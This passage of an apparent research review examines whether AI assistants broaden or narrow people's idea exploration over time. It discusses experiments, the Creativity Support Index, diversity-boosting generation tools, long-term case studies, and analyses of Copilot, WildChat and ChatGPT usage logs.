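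*How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) also suggests that what the writer does matters more than the assistant. Students wrote articles on set topics, including climate change and gun violence, with a different assistant for each article. One assistant, built on GPT-3, asked Socratic questions, and another completed the student's sentences. As a proxy for idea generation, the researchers measured how quickly the meaning of each text expanded as the student wrote. Texts expanded faster with the questions than with sentence completion, but the writer's own active thinking made a much larger difference. The researchers could not assign active thinking, however, and students who thought harder may also have known more about their topic. Because each student changed topic and assistant together, it is also difficult to trace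 any development from one article to the next.

Following people over several sessions reveals little about exploration unless the study also measures their ideas. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers used an AI partner that offered help without being asked, and they had to complete at least four substantial writing sessions in a week. After each session, they rated their satisfaction and the timeliness and helpfulness of the support from 1 to 10, and described their experience in a diary. The ratings don't measure exploration, because a writer could give top scores for help with the same idea all week.

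### Whether habitual use erodes the ability to generate ideas

Some researchers suspect that the main harm will take years to appear. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) propose that habitual use of AI for creative work weakens people's ability to come up with ideas alone. They suggest four ways this could happen. People get less practice at searching for ideas and spend less time in the uncomfortable stage before they have one. They may credit successes to the AI and lose confidence in themselves. They may also become worse judges of ideas, because people learn to judge ideas partly by producing them and seeing how they turn out.

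The process could reinforce itself, since a person with weaker skills gains more from the assistant and so has more reason to use it. It would also be easy to miss, because most studies measure the immediate gain that appears when people work with AI. Gupta and Shabista call this gain augmentation and distinguish it from atrophy, a delayed loss that appears only when people work without AI.

Gupta and Shabista present no new data. They base their argument on studies of earlier technologies, which had mixed results. In one study, people who relied more on satellite navigation over three years had steeper declines in spatial memory. But a 1986 review of many studies found no significant harm to students' computational skills when teachers introduced calculators thoughtfully. Gupta and Shabista propose following people for two to four years and predict that heavier users' unassisted creativity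 scores will fall further, after adjusting for their starting scores.

The short experiments offer little support for this hypothesis. In *When ChatGPT Is Gone*, performance returned to baseline, but if skills had eroded, the ChatGPT users should have done worse than the control group. Gupta and Shabista also expect more harm when AI supplies complete solutions than when it supports a person's own thinking. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse: people's unassisted work was poorer after coaching but showed no reliable loss after ready-made ideas. Neither result rules out a slow decline, because a skill that takes years to weaken might be unchanged after a few days.

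Evidence that AI help can weaken people's later unaided work is stronger outside creative tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people in mathematics and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people performed worse alone and gave up sooner. Giving up sooner could also limit exploration, since people who stop looking early may never get past the obvious ideas, but the experiments did not test this.

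The way an assistant helps also matters in these fields. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practiced mathematics with unrestricted AI and then did worse without it than students who had never used it. A tutor that guided students step by step largely prevented this harm, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' creative tasks, guidance seemed to reduce people's unaided performance.

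One study outside the laboratory followed doctors searching for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that the study compared 795 examinations before the change with 648 after it, and that the AI was not generative. Other things may have changed in the clinics over the same period. A fall in detection also has no direct counterpart in a writer's choice of subjects, because an adenoma is either there or not.

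Surveys of habitual users cannot establish whether dependence on AI reduces creative thinking. *The relationship between dependence on artificial intelligence and creative thinking dispositions* links the two among graduate students in sport sciences, but the link could also arise because people who find it hard to come up with ideas have more reason to depend on an assistant.

Even clear evidence that users' unaided skills had eroded would not show that their exploration had narrowed. With the assistant, the story writer could write about more subjects than before while becoming worse at inventing plots alone. The decline would appear only when she worked without the assistant.

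### What assigned topics leave out

In the main multi-round experiments, the researchers chose the topics:

| Study | Duration and sessions | Topics | Variety measured | Assistant-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When ChatGPT Is Gone* | Eight sessions, on days 1 to 7 and day 30 | Set | Between people, and within one list | Days 1, 7 and 30 |
| Kumar and colleagues, first experiment | Four rounds in about 12 minutes | Set | Within one list, between people, and between a person's earlier and later lists | Last round |
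| Kosmyna and colleagues | Four sessions over four months | Set | Between people in the same group | Fourth session, for former ChatGPT users |
| Luan, Kim and Zhou | Ten consecutive rounds | Set | None (creativity only) | None |
| *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions* | One article with each assistant | Set | Within one text | None |

Assigned topics hide any effect on what people choose to work on, whether an experiment runs for one session or several. When an experimenter assigns a new object each day, even someone who would have stayed with the first object all week has to switch. Someone who would have dropped the task for something else has to finish it.

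An assistant can lead users to explore more within each topic but take up fewer topics, or the reverse. Suppose the story writer normally takes up ten subjects in six months and tries three plots for each, for a total of thirty. With an assistant she tries four plots for each subject, but she finds it so easy to continue that she takes up only five subjects, and her total falls to twenty. An experiment with assigned subjects would detect only the rise from three plots to four, and researchers would conclude that the assistant had broadened her work.

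People also lose nothing by switching ideas in a listing task. Outside the laboratory, taking up a new subject may mean doing research, making false starts and abandoning a half-finished draft. An assistant could make switching easier and people more willing to do it, or it could make the current project so easy to extend that they never change direction.

People who choose their own topics differ far more than an assigned task would suggest. *IRIS* (2026), a study of software that helps writers look back through a document's history, had 11 people write over several sessions, usually seven. One wrote about instant ramen, one about internet scams and one about a family vacation. Two wrote fan fiction about popular young-adult series, and one continued a longer story. The study did not test an assistant's effect on ideas, but it shows the kind of choice that participants in the experiments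 above did not have.

Letting participants choose their own topics would not be enough in so short a study. Each of the *IRIS* writers worked on a single text, so none would have added a new topic after the first session. To learn whether an assistant affected what the ramen writer took up next, a researcher would have to keep observing that writer after the essay was finished.

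## Studies of creativity-support tools

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, were testing software for creative work long before ChatGPT. They call such software a creativity-support tool. *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) defines the term broadly enough to include paints, pianos and typewriters. Whether a tool supports creativity also depends on the task. Microsoft Word supports creativity when a writer drafts a short story in it, but not when a clerk uses it to produce form letters. A researcher can measure how much Word helps the clerk by timing the work, but there is no equally obvious way to measure how much it helps the writer.

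*Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of creativity-support tools published between 2015 and 2024. Ninety percent measured people's experience of using the tool, 54% measured the quality of what people made, and only 15% measured any benefit to the person beyond the work, such as learning or well-being. Thirteen of the 173 examined whether people developed abilities of their own. The review excluded purely observational studies and surveys of how people use existing tools, so it covers little everyday use of assistants.

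Evaluations also tend to be short. Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) note in *Not Just Novelty* that most studies of AI workflows, which lead a person through a task in several AI-assisted steps, last 30 to 60 minutes. Long studies were also scarce before generative AI. For *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools*, Shneiderman and Plaisant (2006) searched a bibliography of the whole field for "longitudinal" and found 67 references from the 1990s and 35 from the first six years of the 2000s.

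### The Creativity Support Index

Fifty of the 173 evaluations used all or part of the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire that Cherry and Latulipe modeled on NASA's survey of workload. It takes about five minutes and covers six factors:

- Exploration: how easily the person could explore and keep track of different ideas.
- Expressiveness: how creative and expressive the person could be.
- Immersion: how absorbed the person became in the activity.
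- Enjoyment: how much the person liked using the tool.
- Results worth effort: whether the outcome justified the work.
- Collaboration: how easily the person could work with other people.

The person rates two statements about each factor from 0 to 10, so each factor receives up to 20 points. The two exploration statements are that it was "easy for me to explore many different ideas, options, designs, or outcomes" and that the tool helped the person keep track of different ideas. Neither rating measures how many ideas the person explored or whether any were new to them.

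The person then sees the factors in pairs and chooses the more important one for the task. Six factors make 15 pairs, and each factor's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5:

score = Σ (factor rating × times chosen) ÷ 3

The weights add up to 15, so the highest possible score is 15 × 20 ÷ 3, or 100. In one of Cherry and Latulipe's studies, 16 people each wrote a story with a partner in Google Docs and gave the tool an average score of 87.73. They rated it 16 out of 20 for exploration, and chose exploration in an average of 2.56 of the five pairs that included it.

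The weighting makes the index adaptable to different tasks, but it can hide a change in exploration. Suppose the short-story writer rates her assistant in January and again in June, and her priorities stay the same:

| Factor | Times chosen | Rating in January | Rating in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results worth effort | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Expressiveness | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Exploration | 3 | 16 | 10 |
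| Enjoyment | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Immersion | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Collaboration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score | – | 67.3 | 76.7 |

Her overall score rises by more than nine points, although she now finds it much harder to explore. If she had never chosen exploration in the paired comparisons, her rating of it would not have affected the score. A study of exploration therefore needs to report the exploration rating separately.

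Even on its own, the exploration rating is imprecise. Cherry and Latulipe measured how consistently people answered the two statements using Cronbach's alpha, which researchers usually want to be at least 0.7. It was 0.47 among 5 photography students, 0.52 among 11 people sketching and 0.79 among 16 people using a color picker. The low figures may be partly because exploring ideas and keeping track of them are different things. For example, an assistant can suggest many plots but make it hard to find an earlier one. When 12 people did the same sketching activity twice, three weeks apart, the correlation between their two exploration ratings was 0.64.

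Cherry and Latulipe suggest giving their questionnaire after every session of a long study. But they warn that scores depend on the tool, the task and the person's expertise, and that only one of these should vary in a comparison. Over six months of ordinary use, all three are likely to vary, because a writer gets better at using the assistant and moves on to other stories, and the company updates the model.

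### Feeling that one has explored

People can sincerely agree that a program makes exploration easy without exploring much themselves. In an early test of the index, people used a drawing program in four or five sessions over 3 to 12 weeks. The exploration statement at that time was about whether they could explore "without a lot of tedious, repetitive interaction". One participant replied that repetition was "just the way I draw". The researchers had watched this person use the same drawing effect again and again without trying alternatives.

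Memory and attention can also mislead people. The story writer may remember an afternoon of reading sixty suggested plots as adventurous, even if she then wrote another story about a family quarrel. She may also have forgotten a similar story she wrote two years ago.

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) measured both what people viewed and how much they felt they had discovered. Xie and Qi work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Their system is for people who are bored with their feed but can't say what they want instead. After a person scrolls through about 20 posts, the system describes the feed, for instance as three-quarters food and fashion, then offers a few directions to click on and asks at most one follow-up question. It then replaces 20 to 30% of the posts at each refresh with posts in the chosen direction.

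In a laboratory session of about 90 minutes, 28 people browsed feeds in which two or three of 14 categories made up about 80% of the posts. Everyone used a plain feed and a feed with a search box. Half then used the guided system, and the other half used a chat window with the same language model, which responded only when they typed something. Each person had 15 minutes to explore with each version.

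| Measure | Plain feed | Search | Open chat | Guided system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories viewed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Increase in entropy, in bits | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| Seconds until first post from a scarce category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
| Self-rated serendipity, from 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 3.64 | 4.31 | 5.72 |

The guided system ranked first on every measure. It increased entropy by 1.24 bits, which multiplies the effective number of categories by 2^1.24, or about 2.4. With the plain feed, the effective number grew by less than 10%.

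People felt that they had made more welcome discoveries with open chat than with search, and the difference was statistically significant. Yet the logs recorded slightly fewer categories with chat, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that chat was better for discovery. The ratings aren't necessarily wrong, because one delightful post can make a session feel serendipitous without making it broad. However, everyone used either the chat window or the guided system last, and by then they may have guessed what the experiment was about.

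The guided sessions were broad partly because the system put the new posts in the feed. A post from a scarce category counted as a discovery if it stayed in view for just two seconds. A category was scarce if it made up less than 5% of the starting feed, so a lifelong hiker could be counted as discovering outdoor activities. People spent longer on the new posts than on the original ones (4.8 seconds each, compared with 2.3), which suggests some interest. The system suggested these subjects and people may have considered them, but the session was too short to show whether anyone pursued them.

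One participant described going from bored to "oh, I'm interested in photography now?" in about two minutes. To measure exploration, researchers need to know things like whether that person took any photographs the following month. Xie and Qi acknowledge that novelty may have inflated the response and that only a longer trial could show whether the effect lasts. People who have seen how narrow their feed is might start looking for new subjects on their own, or they might wait for the system to suggest some.

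### Ideas that are unusual for the model

Other tools try to make the assistant's suggestions less predictable. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built one called the Semantic Repulsion Technique, which works in four steps:

1. The tool sends a language model the same request 12 times and averages the embeddings of the answers. This average represents the model's usual answer.
2. It shows the answers on a map, with the most crowded area in yellow, and finds phrases that keep recurring.
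3. The user sets a slider for how far the next answer should be from the usual one.
4. The tool writes a new answer using two models, a larger one and a smaller one.

At each word, the tool adjusts the larger model's score for every candidate:

adjusted score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

The slider sets λ. Predictable words tend to score highly with both models, so the subtraction lowers their scores the most. The tool also penalizes the recurring phrases and excludes words that the larger model gives a very low probability, which keeps the text readable.

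Khan and Wester tested the tool on 30 requests and report that a strong setting increased semantic diversity by 85 to 167%, depending on the type of task. Diversity here means how far the answers were from the model's usual answer. The average distance between the tool's own answers, which is closer to the normal meaning of diversity, rose by a little over a fifth in creative writing, from 0.40 to 0.49.

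The two distances can move in opposite directions. When Khan and Wester raised λ from 1.2 to 1.8 in creative writing, the distance from the usual answer grew from 0.47 to 0.51, but the distance between answers fell from 0.50 to 0.47. Nonsense can also score high on distance from the usual answer. With only the subtraction switched on, the creative texts were nearly incoherent and scored 0.93, compared with 0.48 for the full tool.

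Sixteen people then rated ready-made texts without knowing which system had produced them. Each person read four responses to each of three tasks: a science-fiction premise, a technical explanation and a brainstorm. The strong setting scored 3.40 out of 5 for originality, compared with 2.85 for ordinary output, but the differences among the four systems were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The differences in usefulness and coherence were significant, and the strong setting had the highest average on both.

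The participants did not write anything with the tool, so the study cannot show whether it broadens anyone's ideas even within a session. Before Khan and Wester explained the map, only four of the 16 participants understood that its yellow area marked the most common answers. Six thought it marked the best ones, a mistake that might lead writers toward the ideas the tool was meant to help them avoid.

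Ten people said the study had changed how they thought about AI-generated text. One planned to look at future responses "from the lens of consensus". This is only an intention, though it could lead to more exploration later. Khan and Wester call for longer studies to test whether this awareness changes creative practice.

Even if it does, the tool compares each answer with what the model usually writes rather than with what the user has written before. If the story writer has spent a year on cannery strikes, another strike story might be far from the model's usual plots and still be very familiar to her, while a shipwreck might be a new subject for her even if it is a cliché for the model.

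### After the novelty wears off

*Not Just Novelty* followed twelve computer-science researchers, nearly all doctoral students, for long enough to see their habits settle. They used a GPT-4 workflow in ten sessions over three weeks. In each session they spent about 20 minutes writing the opening of a Twitter thread meant to interest the public in a technical topic. The workflow suggested everyday examples of the topic, then experiences, situations and anecdotes based on the chosen example, and finally draft openings. Participants could pick, edit or regenerate the suggestions at each step, and change the instructions to the model.

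Long and colleagues interviewed each person three times, and in the later interviews asked when they had come to understand the workflow fully. The average answer was after 4.27 sessions, or about an hour and a half of use. Before then, people were trying out what the workflow could do, and several went along with its suggestions. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 felt they had settled on their own way of using it. One described a fixed routine that gave satisfying results and said, "I kinda stop exploring a new way to improve the result". Another said that choosing among the options had become quicker.

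Over the same period, people's average rating of the workflow's usefulness rose from 5.47 to 6.32 out of 7, and their sense of owning the result rose from 4.28 to 5.21. Long and colleagues conclude that the benefits were not just a novelty effect. The increase in the usefulness rating may be somewhat exaggerated, because one person never felt familiar with the workflow and the researchers counted all ten of that person's sessions as "before". The study also had no comparison group that wrote without the workflow, so practice may explain some of the improvement people saw in their work. Participants were paid up to $150 for completing the study, so the results can't show whether they would have kept using the workflow unpaid.

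It was mainly the tool that people stopped exploring. The distinction between exploring a tool and exploring subjects also applied to the Copilot users whose range of purposes narrowed over time. A settled routine could leave the story writer more attention for finding new subjects, or it could lead her to the same kind of story every time. Some of the researchers used their experience to get more choice. In 14 of their 89 changes to the model's instructions, they asked for more options, typically 10 to 20 instead of the usual handful.

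The participant who never felt familiar with the workflow was the clearest case of someone switching approaches. This person worked on theoretical topics with no obvious everyday uses, so the suggested examples did not fit. From the fourth session on, they tried to make the workflow produce analogies instead, and the results improved after some adjustment. The poor fit between the tool and the topic led this participant to explore more, while most of the people the tool served well settled into a routine.

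Averages also hide differences in how people changed. After the early sessions, four people put in more effort, rewriting more text or refining their instructions. Six became less involved, and some of them described themselves as reviewers of what the system produced. The other two reported no change. In the final week, people could let the model imitate their own earlier openings. Nine liked this, but one found that it hindered creativity because the original version offered styles beyond that person's own.

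Long and colleagues' software logged every suggestion, which ones people bookmarked, and which they carried forward to the next step. These correspond fairly well to ideas suggested, considered and pursued. The logs are therefore unusually suitable for measuring how varied people's ideas were, although Long and colleagues did not do this. A researcher could use them to check whether a person's tenth opening relied on the same kind of example as the third, and whether people bookmarked a narrower range of suggestions as they grew faster at choosing.

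### Case studies that last for months

Three weeks is still short compared with how long people use an assistant. Shneiderman and Plaisant proposed a method for following people longer, called multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case studies. It is "multi-dimensional" because researchers combine observation, interviews, surveys and automatic logs, and "in-depth" because they work closely with each person, sometimes almost as that person's assistant. The method grew out of research on creativity-support tools, and Shneiderman and Plaisant adapted it to software that displays complex data.

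In the modest version, researchers recruit three to five experts, who work on their own problems in their usual surroundings for several weeks to several months. Before the work starts, the researchers record how each expert works without the new tool and agree on what would count as professional success, such as submitting a scientific paper. They train the experts and visit them daily or weekly at first, then less often. Between visits, the software logs what the experts do, and the experts write down problems and insights in a log book. Shneiderman and Plaisant recommend making the log book attractive, since many people are reluctant to keep one.

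Several of these steps would help a study of exploration. Because people do their own work, researchers can see when they change subjects, which isn't possible when topics are assigned. Interviewers ask about other tools, including pencil and paper, so they can learn about ideas that people never type into a chat. A log book could record why the story writer dropped the shipwreck, while a chat record might show only that she stopped mentioning it. Shneiderman and Plaisant also tell researchers to encourage people to use the best tool for the task, so that nobody uses the new one just to please the researchers.

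Researchers can also use the method to study private work. *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a page from HCIL, the University of Maryland laboratory where Shneiderman and Plaisant developed these guidelines, explains that researchers can study analysts who handle confidential data and report the results in general terms. Writers may want a similar arrangement for unpublished drafts.

Case studies are weaker at showing what caused a change. Researchers are supposed to list rival explanations in advance. For the story writer, these would include boredom with family quarrels, a new writing group and a contract for a sea story. With only three to five people and no comparison group, researchers may be unable to rule any of these out. Shneiderman and Plaisant concede that it is often difficult to trace a person's success to a particular tool. They hoped for much larger projects in which 3 to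 10 researchers would follow hundreds of people for one to three years.

The researchers can also influence the result. In a case study that Shneiderman and Plaisant describe, five people agreed to use a data-analysis program for up to six weeks, with weekly visits of about an hour. Two dropped out. The other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made important discoveries with the program. But the researchers had given them extra help and improved the software at their request, which ordinary users could not expect. If someone visited the story writer every week to ask which ideas she had tried, she might well try more of them.

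## Records of how people use chatbots over months

A usage log is a record of real conversations, grouped by user and ordered in time. Researchers can use one to follow thousands of people for months, on topics those people chose themselves, without visiting or interviewing them. Four recent studies used such logs to examine whether people's use of chatbots becomes broader or narrower. Their results conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

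### Fewer uses over time with Copilot

To compare light and heavy users of Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 people who had used it on one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more. The 11,905 people in the sample had 812,650 conversations between April and September 2024. The records did not mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers left out everyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months and assumed the rest were new.

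They then divided each person's active days into quarters. Someone who used Copilot on 40 days had four quarters of ten days, whether those days fell within two months or six. The decline of about 10 to 30% in distinct purposes and subject areas appeared among light, moderate and heavy users.

Hicke and Tomlinson do not describe adjusting for the number of conversations in each quarter, and a drop in that number could explain much of the decline. Suppose a person's conversations fall at random into five equally common subject areas. If the person had five conversations in a quarter instead of ten, the average number of areas covered would fall from about 4.5 to about 3.4, or by about 25%, even though their interests had not changed.

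The share of conversations with a given purpose is less sensitive to this problem. Among heavy users, the share classed as "open-ended discovery" fell in the last quarter. This category includes exploring broad ideas without a particular goal, so its decline is a more direct sign of reduced exploration than the counts are. But it also includes joking with the chatbot or passing the time, and light users showed no significant change.

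### When newcomers change the average

Between the first and last ten days of the study, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all Copilot conversations, while conversations in which people asked for new or revised text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Where individuals changed at all, they typically changed about a third as much as the population did, so the population shift does not by itself show that people had learned to use Copilot for more ambitious work.

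Hicke and Tomlinson attributed most of the population's change to newcomers. They took people who had used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they started. These people had little time to change their habits, yet later starters differed from earlier ones in much the same way as the population had changed.

The range of subjects in a population can widen this way even if no individual's range does. For example, 100 people might ask only about recipes, and in July another 100 might join who ask only about programming. The effective number of subjects in the population then rises from one to two, while the effective number for each person stays at one.

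In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression generally made up less than 10% of the analyzed conversations through most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 13.72%. The paper describes the changing mix of topics as "a broadening of ChatGPT use". That may be true of the population, but the same figures could come from existing users who took up new topics or from new users who arrived with different ones.

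Averaging individual histories avoids this mistake but can hide changes in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. If half the users go from four subjects to eight and the other half from eight to four, the average stays at six. A study of exploration therefore needs to report how many users broadened their range of subjects and how many narrowed it, as well as the average change.

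### WildChat and its flaws

Companies rarely share their logs, so many outside researchers use WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators offered two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations (*WildChat*, 2024). The first version had about a million conversations, and a later one has 4.8 million. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but warns that nobody knows much about who the users are.

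WildChat is much better for studying conversations than for following individuals. It has no user accounts, so researchers group conversations by a scrambled version of the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The creators noticed that some people's addresses changed mid-conversation. Several people can also share an address. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of identifying people by how they write prompts, treats both problems as sources of error.

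These errors can look like changes in exploration. If the short-story writer's address passes to a neighbor who asks about taxes, she appears to have taken up a new subject. If she gets a new address, her record splits into two shorter ones, and when she later returns to her story about the fight over the will, it looks like another person's new idea.

Many of the conversations also came from automated programs. Hicke and Tomlinson found that templates account for 39% of the 4.8 million conversations. The most common one, a prompt for the model to play a character named Zexy in a gaming group's chat, appears more than 200,000 times. They used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid the heaviest automated use.

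WildChat's users are unusual too. They came to a website that offered free access to GPT models, and even the occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its light ones. *Trust No Bot* (2024) adds that WildChat's data collection may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson got a different result when they repeated their count of purposes and subject areas in WildChat. Light and moderate users covered more of them over time, and heavy users showed no significant change. The Copilot result describes individuals more reliably because Microsoft identified people through account logins and cookies. If a WildChat address passed from one person to another, the two could look like one person with widening interests.

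### Familiar wording, new requests

People can ask for new things in familiar ways. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated what people asked for from how they asked, and examined both in the first messages of 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. In "Please write a story about a shipwreck", for example, the story is part of the request and "please" is part of the wording.

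One person's requests remained varied over seven sessions and included a Python program, a school email, song lyrics and a story. Their wording became plainer over the same sessions, as they stopped writing "please" and "I need" and began adding "simple words only".

For each new session, Zhu and colleagues found the person's most similar earlier request. If the embedding distance between the two was at least 0.125, they counted the new request as a new type. They did the same for wording. Their main results come from 2,032 long-term users, who had at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days. On average, the number of types grew as follows:

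types of request ≈ 0.645 × number of sessions + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 × ln(number of sessions + 0.768) + 0.450

The formulas give about 13.8 types of request and 3.5 types of wording after 20 sessions. People settled on two to four types of wording within about five sessions, but kept making a new type of request in roughly two of every three sessions. The results were similar with other reasonable thresholds.

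The count of request types is the closest measure in these studies to a new-idea rate, and it shows no sign of the slowdown that Heaps' law predicts. However, a new type of request is not always a new idea. If the story writer asks for a shipwreck plot and then a poem about the same shipwreck, she may have made two types of request while pursuing one idea.

In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) removed consecutive conversations that were very similar or very close together in time, which may also have made requests look more varied. This filter gets rid of spam, but it can also remove real returns to an idea. Half of the long-term users had 14 sessions or fewer, so the later part of each curve is based on a smaller group of people who kept using the site.

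People kept making new types of requests, but their requests became more like the ones just before them. Zhu and colleagues shuffled each person's sessions many times to check whether this was simply a result of having more sessions. The trend almost disappeared in the shuffled records, so it depended on the order of the requests. Someone who asks for help with one chapter after another could produce this pattern, as Darwin did when he read one book after another about barnacles.

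Different people's wording did not become more alike. The average distance between users stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one person's successive sessions was between 0.08 and 0.11. People apparently settled into their own habits instead of learning a common way to address a chatbot.

Settled habits seemed to loosen when people changed models. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and later tried GPT-4. These people's wording differed more between their last few GPT-3.5 sessions and their first few GPT-4 sessions than it did among those GPT-3.5 sessions. The researchers interpret this as renewed exploration.

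The comparison cannot distinguish exploration from a single change of habit. If someone always wrote "please" to GPT-3.5 and never wrote it to GPT-4, the two sets of sessions would differ even though the person's wording never varied with either model. Sessions from consecutive runs of five are also farther apart on average (five places) than sessions within the same run (two places), so a slow drift in wording would produce some difference at any point in the record. People also chose to switch to GPT-4, perhaps because they had new tasks in mind.

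### More topics in donated histories

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found the clearest increase in breadth. They paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. The histories contain 138,231 conversations, and the average participant had been active for nearly two years. Most of the conversations probably took place before the participants had heard of the study, so they had less reason than WildChat's users to change what they wrote.

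Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the topic of each conversation, then used software and their own judgment to group the descriptions into 40 broad topics, such as health, finance and roleplay. They used Shannon entropy to measure how varied each person's topics were. Average entropy rose from about 1.0 in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, the effective number of topics for a typical person roughly doubled, from 2.7 to 5.5.

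GPT-4o's topic labels matched the researchers' own in 70% of 50 sampled conversations. Random errors can make a person's topics look more varied than they are, but they could explain the increase only if they became more common over time.

A bigger concern is that Karnam and colleagues describe no adjustment for the number of conversations. Someone with two conversations in a period can score at most 0.69, and a score of 1.7 requires at least six. If people used ChatGPT more in 2025 than in early 2024, their scores could have risen without any change in their interests.

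People also became more likely to follow ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take a conversation. Among conversations that went beyond a single exchange, the share in which people followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. A suggestion can lead the story writer to a new plot or help her extend the current one. Karnam and colleagues did not examine whether people who followed more suggestions discussed more topics.

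### Why the results differ

| Study and data | Measure | Change over time | Adjustment for number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicke and Tomlinson, Copilot, 2024 | Distinct purposes and subject areas | Down by about 10 to 30% | None described |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, WildChat, 2023–2024 | Distinct purposes and subject areas | Up for light and moderate users | None described |
| Zhu and colleagues, WildChat, 2023–2024 | Types of request and of wording | Requests kept changing, wording settled | Counted by session |
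| Zhu and colleagues, WildChat, 2023–2024 | Distance from recent requests | Down | Compared with shuffled sessions |
| Karnam and colleagues, ChatGPT, 2023–2025 | Entropy of topics | Up from about 1.0 to 1.7 | None described |

Some of these results are compatible. In her first month with a chatbot, the story writer might ask for plots, recipes and pictures. By the sixth month, she might ask only for plots, wording each request the same way but looking for a different plot each time. She would be using the chatbot for fewer purposes and varying her wording less, while pursuing more new story ideas than before.

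The Copilot and ChatGPT results are harder to reconcile because both concern how many subjects a person discusses. Neither study describes an adjustment for the number of conversations, so both results could have arisen because people used Copilot less over time and ChatGPT more. A researcher with access to the data could check this with rarefaction, which compares equal numbers of conversations.

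The studies also differed in whom they included. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people who still used ChatGPT and had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. This excluded people who found ChatGPT useful for one thing and then stopped using it. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have met the requirements for conversations and days. Hicke and Tomlinson's sample included many people who tried Copilot for a few days and stopped.

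People who keep using a chatbot may have been more adventurous from the start. Zhu and colleagues found that people's expected remaining time on the site was about 5 to 6% longer for each 0.01 increase in the average distance between the wording of their first few sessions. A study restricted to long-term users will therefore probably include too many people who experimented early on, although the finding does not show that varied wording makes people stay.

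Newcomers could also have affected the ChatGPT result. Karnam and colleagues plotted variety by calendar date instead of by how long each person had used ChatGPT. If people who joined in 2025 had broader interests than those who joined in 2023, average variety would have risen even if no individual's use became more varied. Hicke and Tomlinson compared each person's last quarter with their first, so newcomers could not distort their Copilot result this way.

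The products differed too. Bing Copilot was closely connected to web search, and the study covered only six months. Over the much longer period that Karnam and colleagues examined, ChatGPT gained new features, including the spoken conversations that came with GPT-4o. After GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5, the share of conversations about programming fell by 52% and the share about health rose by 33%. People may have brought more subjects to ChatGPT because it could help with more of them.

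### A feedback loop between chatbots and their users

A chatbot may also learn from the people it influences. Companies train models on what people write and prefer, the models repeat popular beliefs back to users, and the users' next messages become training data. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop could make a population's beliefs less varied. Their lock-in hypothesis is that it will eventually lead people to agree on false beliefs that are hard to change.

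In one mathematical model, a chatbot and a group of people all estimate an unknown number. Each person gathers imperfect evidence and also receives the chatbot's estimate, which is based on everyone's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the chatbot earlier. They therefore count their own evidence again and become too confident.

The result depends on two weights. The chatbot gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. When confidence passes from the people to the chatbot and back again, the total is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The critical threshold is:

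(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Up to the threshold, new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. Above it, the echoes of old beliefs grow faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 are enough to reach the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they note that the weight given to each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the chatbot divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the size of the group cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ above 1, so people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

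This model describes converging beliefs, not exploration itself. The people in it all estimate the same number throughout, so they never choose what to investigate. Real writers could share a false belief about shipwrecks while each kept finding new plots.

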